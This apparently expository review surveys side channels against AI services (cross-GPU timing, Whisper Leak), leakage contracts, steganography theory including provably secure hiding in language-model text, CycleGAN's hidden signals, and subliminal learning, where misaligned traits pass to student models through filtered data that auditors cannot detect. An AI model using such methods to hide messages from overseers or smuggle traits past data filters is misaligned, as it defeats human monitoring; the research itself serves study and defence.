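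Error correction works well against random faults, which rarely put three flips in the same 16 bytes. Rowhammer makes this more likely because it produces flips in bulk, and an attacker can look for the places where they cluster. Unlike a timing leak, Rowhammer alters the memory's contents, so someone with a correct copy could find the errors.

### Timing leaks between graphics processors

Cloud companies often give each customer a separate graphics processor, but this doesn't fully isolate customers from one another, because two graphics processors in the same server share its main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that a customer without special privileges can time reads from this memory and detect when a program on the other processor is using it.

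Two cooperating customers could use this to send each other 20 bits a second. A customer could also spy on someone else's language model. Answer lengths estimated from the timings had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. The timings also revealed whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy when refusals and answers were weighted equally. The leak depends on sustained traffic. The researchers could not detect a usable signal from one widely used set of serving software, which sent its data in bursts.

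*CloakLM* (2026), published five months earlier, concluded that timing attacks on shared connections could reveal only coarse facts, such as a model's size or design. The later attacks also recover very little about each conversation, but an eavesdropper who detects a refusal may learn that a customer asked for something forbidden. The severity of a leak depends on which facts it reveals as well as how many.

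### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper doesn't even need to share a computer with the model. When someone uses a chatbot over the internet, encryption hides the words of the conversation, but the usual methods preserve their length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can therefore see the size and timing of each message. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this information is enough to identify a conversation's topic.

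The researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

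Their measure of success combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. It is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50. The table gives the best result for five of the models:

| Model | Sizes only | Timings only | Best overall |
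|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the best score was above 97 per cent. Google and Anthropic sent several tokens at a time, which hides the length of each token and probably helped lower the scores for their models. This can't fully explain the lower scores, because Amazon's Nova Pro seemed to send single tokens and its best score was still only 77.5 per cent.

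A real eavesdropper would have to find a few sensitive conversations among many ordinary ones. McDonald and Bar Or considered a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. They projected that, for the same 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms.

That projection is less certain than it looks. For several models, the projected precision drops from 100 per cent to 10.5 per cent when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce this drop, so the tests were probably about that size. A test of that size could easily miss an actual false-alarm rate of one in 5,000. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, that rate would give the eavesdropper ten false alarms for every correct find. McDonald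 and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. On the other hand, their classifiers improved with more training data, and they didn't test longer conversations, which might leak more.

They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the results in the table predate the fixes.

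OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each message. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or think this is probably enough to make the attack impractical for now. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini it lowered the score only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent. Adding fake messages had a similar effect on that model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending messages of equal size at a constant rate would give much stronger protection but use more bandwidth and delay the answers.

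### Evolved circuits

Physical effects that a description leaves out can also matter when there is no attacker. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a chip whose logic gates and connections can be set by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting five volts for one and zero volts for the other. Thompson (1997) describes the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, first presented at a conference in 1996.

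The task would have been trivial with a clock, but the circuit had only 100 logic cells and no clock. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits determined what the cells did and how they were connected. The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it ten half-second tones and scored the difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. It kept the best string unchanged and produced 49 new ones by combining and mutating the better performers. The best of the original circuits gave a constant five volts whichever tone was played. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones without visible error.

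During the search, the circuits produced signals that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors, which designers use so that its output is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The search did not require this, and the evolved circuits also used the voltages in between.

Thompson fixed the outputs of cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. Fixing some cells made the circuit perform worse even though they had no connection through which they could affect the output. An engineer reading the circuit diagram would have removed these cells as useless, but they may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

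The choice of score also mattered. In earlier attempts, Thompson scored only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, and the search failed. Scoring the voltage rewarded small improvements that the digital description leaves out.

A few years later, another search at Sussex produced the accidental radio described earlier. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, explain how the score made this possible. Layzell was trying to make ten transistors oscillate at 25 kilohertz. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

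a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. Amplified radio waves earned credit for strength, and they were steady enough during the brief measurement to earn credit for frequency as well.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, but some of these depended on their surroundings and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring, and failed without it. Replacing transistors with nominally identical ones changed an oscillator's frequency by up to 30 per cent.

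Bird and Layzell argue that a search run in simulation could not have invented the radio, because programmers simulate only the effects they think are relevant. Simulation would therefore have prevented the search from exploiting physical effects nobody had considered, although a search can still exploit mistakes in the simulation.

### Constant-time programming

Cryptographers responded to timing attacks with constant-time programming. A constant-time program's running time may vary with public inputs but must not depend on secrets. Under the usual rules, a secret must not determine which instructions the program runs or which memory addresses it accesses, and must not be an input to any instruction whose duration depends on its inputs.

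Suppose a program must return 23 if a secret bit s is 1 and 42 if it is 0. An ordinary program would branch on s, and the two branches may take different times, which would reveal s. The programmer can avoid the branch by calculating 42 − 19s. But Reineke points out that some processors multiply by zero faster than by other numbers, so on those processors this version leaks s too. To write a safe program, the programmer has to know which instructions vary in how long they take, and the instruction set doesn't normally specify this.

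Spectre revealed another gap in these rules. A program can follow all of them on the path it officially takes and still leak a secret on a path the processor starts down by mistake and then abandons.

### Leakage contracts

A leakage contract adds the missing information to the instruction set by listing what each instruction may reveal. For Reineke's small processor, a contract might list the divisor as something every division reveals. We can get a program's contract trace without knowing anything about caches or cycles, by following the program as the instruction set describes it and recording everything the contract lists for each instruction.

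Let C(a) be the contract trace of a run that starts with registers and memory a. Let A(a, m) be everything the attacker observes when the rest of the processor starts in state m. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all a, a′ and m,

C(a) = C(a′) implies A(a, m) = A(a′, m)

In other words, any two runs the attacker can tell apart must have different contract traces. Both runs start from the same m, so the condition doesn't cover differences left over from earlier activity.

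If the attacker can see when each instruction finishes, Reineke's processor satisfies the contract that reveals every divisor. This contract reveals more than necessary, because divisions by 7 and by 42 both take 32 cycles. A more precise contract would reveal only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor violates a contract that reveals the number being divided but not the divisor. Dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 give the same contract trace, but the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32.

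A contract trace is a sufficient summary in the sense of the first section, because once we know the trace and the starting state m, knowing more about the registers and memory doesn't help us predict what the attacker observes. The contract adds back the security-relevant details that the instruction set's summary omits, but still leaves out nearly everything else about the chip.

Contracts also let hardware designers and programmers work separately. The designers show that the processor satisfies the contract, and the programmers show that changing the secret never changes the program's contract trace. Two runs that differ only in the secret then have equal traces, so they look the same to the attacker, who learns nothing about the secret. Any processor satisfies a contract that reveals everything, but no program that handles secrets could be shown to be safe under it. A contract that reveals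 less gives programmers more freedom but makes the processor harder to build.

*Contract-Aware Secure Compilation* (Guarnieri and Patrignani, 2020) describes contracts that specify what a processor may leak, including through Spectre. The traditional constant-time rules correspond to a contract that lets the processor leak which instructions run and which addresses they use, but only on the path the program actually takes. Simple processors that never run ahead satisfy this contract. For a simple processor that does run ahead, the contract must also allow leaks of the instructions and addresses on mistaken paths. Some compilers, the programs that translate code for a processor, prevent Spectre by inserting an instruction after every branch to stop the processor from running ahead. A compiler that takes the contract into account could omit these instructions on chips that already prevent the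 leak.

Researchers have proved that several small open-source processors satisfy such contracts, but their methods don't yet scale to complex commercial chips. Geier and colleagues search for violations instead. They simulate two copies of a processor running the same program on different data, chosen so that the contract traces match, and check whether the copies take different numbers of cycles. They found violations in BOOM, a complex open-source design that runs instructions ahead of time. Other researchers have used similar tests to find previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. These tests can't prove that a processor has no remaining leaks.

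ARM and Intel now guarantee that the timing of certain instructions doesn't depend on the data they process. But these guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution, and Reineke considers it an open question how to precisely express the guarantees as contracts.

Mosier and colleagues criticise many contracts for listing only the kinds of leak that researchers already know about. The formal definition is stricter, since a processor with an unlisted leak would violate the contract, but only if A includes the observation that exposes the leak. In Geier and colleagues' tests, for example, the attacker sees only the total number of cycles, so a processor that passed could still leak to someone who measures its power use. Other researchers have proved a separate contract for power leaks on one small processor, using a model of what an attacker could learn from its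 power consumption.

Leakage contracts do not cover effects missing from their model of the attacker or the processor. The message sizes in Whisper Leak come from the way a service sends its answers, so even a perfectly secure processor would not hide them. Leakage contracts also do not cover Rowhammer, because they limit what an attacker can read and assume that memory keeps its contents until an instruction changes them.

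## Steganography

Side channels leak information through timing, power use or message sizes, whereas steganography hides it in the message itself, where an observer is already looking. Unlike encryption, which conceals only the content of a secret message, steganography also conceals the message's existence.

### The prisoners' problem

Researchers usually start from the prisoners' problem, posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will punish them at the first sign of a hidden message. Alice has to get her plans to Bob in letters that look ordinary to the warden.

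Simmons explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) that the problem grew out of arms control. Under a ban on nuclear tests, one country might host another's monitoring system. The monitoring country would encrypt its messages so that the host could not forge them, and would give the host a decryption key to prove that they contained only the agreed information. Simmons pointed out that this check fails if each message has two valid encrypted forms. Both decrypt to the same text, so the host finds nothing wrong, but the receiver can tell which form arrived and thus learns one hidden bit. The host's summary of the message is the decrypted text, which puts both forms in the same equivalence class.

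Hiding a bit in the choice between two valid forms of a message doubles a forger's chance of success. Suppose a genuine message must end in 16 zeros when decrypted. A forger who picks an encrypted message at random succeeds once in 65,536 attempts if each message has one valid form, and once in 32,768 if each has two. Simmons later found digital signature schemes that avoid this tradeoff. They allow a huge number of valid signatures for each message, and the choice among them can carry as much information as the message itself.

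### Cachin's measure

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Researchers call text without a hidden message cover text. Let P_C(x) be the probability that Alice sends the text x when she is hiding nothing, and P_S(x) the probability that she sends it when she is hiding something. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two:

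D = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the system is perfectly secure, meaning the warden can do no better by studying the letter than by guessing without it.

A small positive D still limits the warden. If the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−D). With D at 0.1, the warden misses at least 93 per cent of letters that hide a message. But evidence accumulates, and over 100 independent letters this minimum chance of a miss falls to about one in a thousand.

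Suppose Alice normally describes the weather by choosing at random among "cold", "chilly", "cool" and "fresh", with equal probability. She and Bob agree that the four words stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, so each choice now carries two bits. A note with 20 such choices carries 40 bits, enough to spell an eight-letter word at five bits per letter.

This is not yet secure, because messages have patterns of their own. If 00 means "no news" and Alice sends it half the time, and the other three a sixth of the time each, "cold" appears twice as often as usual. The relative entropy is

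¼ · log₂(¼ / ½) + ¾ · log₂(¼ / ⅙) ≈ 0.19 bits per choice.

At any fixed false-alarm rate, a warden who counts words can, in the long run, halve the chance of missing the message with about every five additional word choices.

Encryption removes the pattern. Before their arrest, Alice and Bob memorise a key of random bits, and Alice flips each message bit where the matching key bit is 1. If the message is 00 and the next two key bits are 10, she gets 10 and writes "cool". Bob flips the same bits back. Because the key is random, every message produces each of the four words a quarter of the time. The warden therefore sees exactly the ordinary distribution, and D is zero.

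### Couplings and capacity

Writers seldom choose among equally likely words. Suppose Alice ordinarily writes "cold" three times in four and "chilly" once in four, and wants to send one encrypted bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She can use these joint probabilities:

| Encrypted bit | "cold" | "chilly" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

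She always writes "cold" for a 0 and tosses a coin to choose between the two words for a 1. The bottom row of the table matches her ordinary habits, so the warden learns nothing. A table like this, which pairs two distributions without changing the totals of either, is called a coupling.

*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) presents a theorem by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that a way of encoding messages is perfectly secure if and only if it follows a coupling of the encrypted message with the cover text. This is close to a restatement of the definitions, because encryption fixes the marginal distribution of the message, and perfect security requires the text to have the same distribution as ordinary text.

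The other theorem identifies the couplings that carry the most information. Let X be the encrypted message, S the text Alice sends, and H the entropy, which is the average uncertainty in bits. The information that S gives about X is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

Every coupling has the same H(X) and H(S), so the one with the lowest joint entropy H(X, S) carries the most information. In the example, it carries 1 + 0.81 − 1.5, or about 0.31 bits. "Chilly" tells Bob that the bit is 1, while "cold" only makes 0 twice as likely as 1, so Alice has to spread her message over many words. If she ignored the bit and wrote as usual, her letters would be equally secure but would carry none of the message.

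*Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) notes that finding the best coupling is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. For problems small enough to list every outcome, fast approximations come within about half a bit of the lowest joint entropy. For larger ones, such as long passages from a language model, Sokota and colleagues build the coupling piece by piece, with no guarantee of how close it comes to the best. The result is still a coupling, so a poor approximation reduces Alice's capacity but does not weaken secrecy.

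A coupling can carry at most H(S), the entropy of the cover text, which is two bits per choice with the four equally likely synonyms and 0.81 bits with the unequal pair. Wang and Moulin prove in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that Alice can approach this limit over a long series of independent choices if she composes the text herself and the warden only reads it.

Her capacity falls if she has to start from an existing text or picture and change it only a little. Wang and Moulin work out the case in which the cover is a string of random bits and she may alter at most a fraction d of them, up to a half. The capacity per bit is then

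−d · log₂ d − (1 − d) · log₂(1 − d)

Even if Alice may alter only 11 per cent of the cover's bits, she can still send one hidden bit for every two bits of cover.

Perfect security protects Alice against every possible test, but a real warden uses a particular one. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, calculate how much she can send past a given detector that she knows. If the channel is free of noise, she can use any sequence that the detector accepts, so the capacity per symbol is

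(1/n) · log₂(number of accepted sequences of length n)

for large n. One of their detectors rejects any string of bits in which more than half are ones. It accepts 11 of the 16 strings of length four. For strings of length 100 it rejects nearly half of all possibilities, yet this reduces what Alice can send only from 100 bits to about 99.1. As the strings grow longer, the capacity approaches one bit per bit, the same as with no detector at all. Even a warden who insisted on exactly 50 ones in every 100 would leave her about 96 bits. The tank inspector had the same difficulty, since checking one average left nine of the ten temperatures free.

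### What the theorem assumes

The coupling theorem requires that the prisoners share a secret key and know the cover distribution exactly, and that the warden only reads their messages. It does not establish whether real prisoners could meet these conditions.

Alice and Bob must agree on the key before the warden starts watching, and flipping bits uses up one key bit for every message bit. A warden who obtains the key can decrypt the word choices and read the message. If Alice reuses the same few key bits throughout a letter, repeated messages produce repeated words and the pattern returns. She can stretch a short key with a program that generates random-looking numbers, but she is then secure only if the warden lacks the computing power to tell those numbers from truly random ones.

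Exact knowledge of the cover distribution is harder to get. Suppose Alice believes she uses the four synonyms equally often, but her earlier letters contain "cold" 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each. Her encrypted messages use each word a quarter of the time, so the relative entropy is about 0.64 bits per choice, over three times the figure for her unencrypted messages with an accurate model. Encryption doesn't correct this because the error is in her model of ordinary text.

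The right distribution also changes with events. Alice's four words for cold would look odd in a heatwave, however carefully she balanced them. Cachin allows for this by making both distributions depend on circumstances everyone knows, such as the news or the local weather.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure method that requires less knowledge of the source, provided each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. Alice needs to know an upper limit on that number but none of the probabilities. As her texts grow longer, the rate of hidden bits approaches the source's entropy. The paper also proves that some assumption about the source is necessary. Ordinary correspondence fits the assumption made here badly, because a word can depend on something the writer mentioned pages earlier.

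Cachin warns that encrypted messages would be perfectly hidden if the cover distribution were strings of random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange such letters. The theorem compares hidden messages with ordinary traffic and assumes that the ordinary traffic is acceptable.

The last condition fails if the warden also edits the letters, because replacing "cool" with "chilly" keeps the meaning but changes the hidden bits.

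### CycleGAN's hidden photographs

Steganography can arise without anyone intending to hide anything. CycleGAN trains neural networks to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. One network turns photographs into maps and another does the reverse. Training rewards them for producing images that a second pair of networks cannot distinguish from real ones. It also rewards them for reconstruction, so a photograph turned into a map and back should match the original.

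These aims conflict because a map omits most of what a photograph contains, so many photographs, with different roof colours or trees, correspond to the same map. The designers hoped the reconstruction reward would make the map's visible features correspond to those of the photograph.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained such a system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. When they gave it a photograph it had not seen in training, the reconstruction was nearly identical to the original. It included a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the intermediate map showed that roof as plain grey. The networks could not have memorised the dots, so the information had to be in the map.

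Chu and colleagues looked for the hidden information by increasing the local contrast of the map. This revealed a fine pattern in areas that had seemed blank, which a real map treated the same way did not show. They then added random noise to generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed. Noise of about three grey levels, too faint to see, did nearly as much damage as any larger amount, while noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did very little. The hidden information was therefore mostly in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, not in the streets and buildings that a person would read. Saving the map as a JPEG, a common format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

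In another test, the researchers edited a tree into a grassy field in the photograph, then did the same at a different spot. Each tree slightly changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees. This is good evidence that the faint pattern encodes the photograph's contents, because the researchers could use it to add trees to the reconstruction. The change for each tree spread well beyond the tree's position, but the network could still reconstruct the tree when they removed the distant part.

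Adversarial examples work by the same mechanism. For almost any map, Chu and colleagues could find a faint alteration that made the second network produce a photograph of their choice. The alteration needed shrank during training, so the second network was becoming more sensitive to such signals while the first was learning to produce them. Training produced the sender's code and the receiver's ability to read it at the same time, whereas Alice and Bob had to agree on a code in advance.

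By Cachin's measure this was poor steganography. It used no key, and anyone who turned up the contrast could see that the maps were unusual. People missed the hidden details because they judged the maps by eye. Chu and colleagues suggest adding an extra layer to the map where the networks could store the missing details openly, so that they would not need to hide them, but had not tested this. Training data can also pass on traits unintentionally, even when the model that learns from the data was not trained together with the model that produced it.

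### Language models as cover

Language models largely meet the condition about the cover distribution. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and separate software normally draws one at random. Someone who uses the model to write cover text therefore has the exact probabilities that Alice could only estimate. A recipient with the same model, the same preceding text and a shared key can recover a message hidden in the choice of tokens.

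*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports a system that uses close to 100 per cent of the available entropy and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged at every step. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it hid up to about 1,550 bits a second. Its key seeds a pseudorandom number generator, so it is not guaranteed to be secure against a warden with unlimited computing power. For practical purposes, though, programs can now hide nearly as much information in fluent text as theory allows.

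The limit depends on how predictable the text is. In an article about bacteria, a model may assign nearly all the probability after "E." to "coli", so putting another word there to carry a message would reveal that the text was hiding one. If the software always picks the most probable token, and the warden knows the model and the prompt, the text has no entropy and cannot carry a perfectly hidden message.

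Yan and Murawaki also separate two differences that the word "undetectable" can blur:

distance(real text, hidden-message text) ≤ distance(real text, model's text) + distance(model's text, hidden-message text)

Their system reduces the last term almost to zero but does not reduce the one before it. In a prison where people write their own letters, a warden might become suspicious because a letter reads as if a machine wrote it. A hidden message is much less likely to raise suspicion where everyone expects text from that model, as in a chatbot's answers.

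These results rely on a program that controls the random draw. The model only supplies probabilities and does not need to be able to encode or decode anything. The results therefore leave open whether a language model could hide messages by itself. Without control of the draw, it would have to shift its own probabilities according to the message, and its reader would need to know the code. To be perfectly secure, it would also have to make those shifts cancel out over all the messages it might send.

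## Hidden traits in training data

One language model can pass information to another without anyone planning it, unlike Alice and Bob, who agreed on their code in advance. Developers often train a model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher, and they usually filter those outputs first to remove anything the student shouldn't learn. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from filtered outputs that have nothing to do with those traits. The preprint came out in July 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

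### The owl experiment

In the main experiment, the researchers used a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to tell the teacher that it loved owls. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers and discarded any answer that wasn't a plain list in the right format. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

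The student model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12 per cent of the time, so training on numbers was not enough to produce the higher rate. Traits also passed to the student through code.

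Misalignment, here a tendency to give harmful answers, spread in the same way. Scientific American reports that the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from a misaligned teacher's number lists. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers. In another version, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while the students of aligned teachers did not.

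Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits in the data. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could identify the trait. None of these methods worked reliably.

A small statistical difference could easily escape such checks. Suppose the owl teacher follows a number ending in 4 with one beginning with 8 in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for the original model. Nobody could see this in a single list, but a training set with 10,000 numbers ending in 4 would contain about 1,200 of these pairs instead of 1,100, a gap about three times the usual random variation. An auditor with access to the original model could detect the gap but would find nothing in it to suggest a connection with owls.

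The best evidence that the lists contain no hidden meaning is that they usually work only on the model that produced them. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

### A theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. The student takes one small step of gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs whatever. If this step changes the student's weights by Δ_S, then

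Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The product on the left is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The step therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher, even if the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Close to the starting weights, a network's outputs change almost in proportion to its weights. Let the matrix J contain these proportions for the outputs that the student copies. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. Gradient descent on the squared difference gives

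Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying both sides by Δ_T gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η |JΔ_T|²

which cannot be negative because it is a square. The square appears only because the same J describes both networks, and this is where the proof needs the shared starting weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its owl score is a, and its number output is a + b. Training the teacher to favour owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student that copies only the number output will raise both weights equally and stop when each is 0.5. Its number output then matches the teacher's, but its owl score has risen too, from 0 to 0.5. If the student were built on a different base model, whose number output was b − a, it would reach a number output of 1 by lowering a to −0.5 and raising b to 0.5,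 so its owl score would fall.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small image network. They trained a teacher to classify handwritten digits, then trained a student only to match some of the teacher's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning. The student also learned to classify digits, although it never saw a digit or the teacher's answers about digits.

The theorem allows the product to be zero, which happens when the copied outputs do not reflect the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to copy only the teachers' answers about handwritten digits. In a small, fully connected network, the student made the mistake about 41 per cent as often as its teacher. In convolutional networks, which analyse a picture patch by patch, students hardly ever made it.

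The theorem covers only one small training step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that in the digit experiment, the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the teacher's trait throughout training, and that this alignment helped transfer the trait. The theorem also gives only the direction of the effect, which could be too small to notice. It does not strictly apply to the main owl experiment, where a system prompt changed the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. However, Cloud and colleagues also got transfer from fine-tuned teachers, whose weights do change.

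### The search for the mechanism

Zur and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (2025). A language model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of some unrelated ones. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher model that favors owls will write "087" more often, and a student model that learns to do the same will also become more likely to write "owl".

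Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that traits still transferred when they restricted training to tokens that were not entangled. They traced most of the signal to a small number of divergence tokens, where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the student's training removed the effect. This locates the signal but doesn't explain why a teacher's fondness for owls would change the numbers it writes.

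Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the connection between the trait and the data depends on meaning. For instance, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used each noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a connection that the model had learned from its training text. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

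This suggests that the connection is largely an accident of how the weights are arranged, in which case the numbers contain no clue to owls for an auditor to find. But Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the test. They added the noise to both models, so it may have made the student easier to influence as well as making the teacher's numbers more distinctive.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how lists of meaningless numbers can transmit a trait. A steering vector is a set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that a system prompt such as "You love cats" made to the teacher's activity, and used it as a steering vector. When they added the vector to a model with no such prompt, the model's number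 lists still transmitted the trait. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector, the lists transmitted almost none of it.

Training on the lists gave the student a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the student's new preference. The vector affects the model's answers about animals in a meaningful way and its continuations of number lists in an arbitrary way. The student learns the vector from its arbitrary effects and so acquires the meaningful ones too. The arbitrary effects differ from model to model, which would explain why a student with another base model doesn't learn the preference.

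This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to Qwen2.5 never made it name the animal, and none of the four transferred through number lists.

Hadley and Gultepe, however, found this mechanism only when they had used a steering vector to create the teacher. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without a matching vector, and training a single vector on those teachers' lists did not transfer the trait. The two groups derived their vectors differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in models cannot fully account for it. It is therefore not yet established that a single vector explains every case.

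### Transfer between related traits

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that similar traits often produce similar lists, which they would have no reason to do if the connections between traits and numbers were completely random. They trained students on the outputs of teachers with different favourite colours, animals or cities, and measured how much the probability of each of 30 possible answers rose. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

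The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7 per cent of cases. Because each trait had 29 competitors, a random ranking would have put it first in only about 3 per cent. In the other 75.3 per cent of cases, the trait that gained the most was often related to the teacher's.

Zhao and Zhong also tested what predicts these patterns. When the training data were number lists, the similarity between two teachers' shifts in number probabilities correlated with transfer at 0.63 for colours and between 0.28 and 0.36 for cities, animals and trees. A measure based on entangled tokens had almost no correlation with transfer. The connection between "emerald" and any particular number may therefore be arbitrary, while "emerald" and "green" shift number probabilities in similar ways because the model represents them similarly.

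### Screening by meaning

A filter that reads training data for unwanted content judges the text by its meaning and discards the exact choice of words. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested how much information word choice can carry. They used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about other things, such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95 out of 1.

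Students trained on paraphrases by the teacher that favoured dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, such as a claim that dolphins are "vicious bullies". The students' preference still rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, close to the increases from sentences unrelated to the animals.

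Someone can also transmit a trait by selecting existing data. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that works on preference data, in which each example pairs a better response to a question with a worse one. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe how it scores each pair:

w = [log P(better | s) − log P(worse | s)] − [log P(better) − log P(worse)]

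Here, s is a system prompt describing the trait, and P is the probability a model assigns to a response. The score measures how much the prompt increases the model's preference for the better response. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores after adjusting for length. Each pair comes from an ordinary dataset and seems unrelated to the trait, so a filter that checks pairs one at a time has no basis for removing it.

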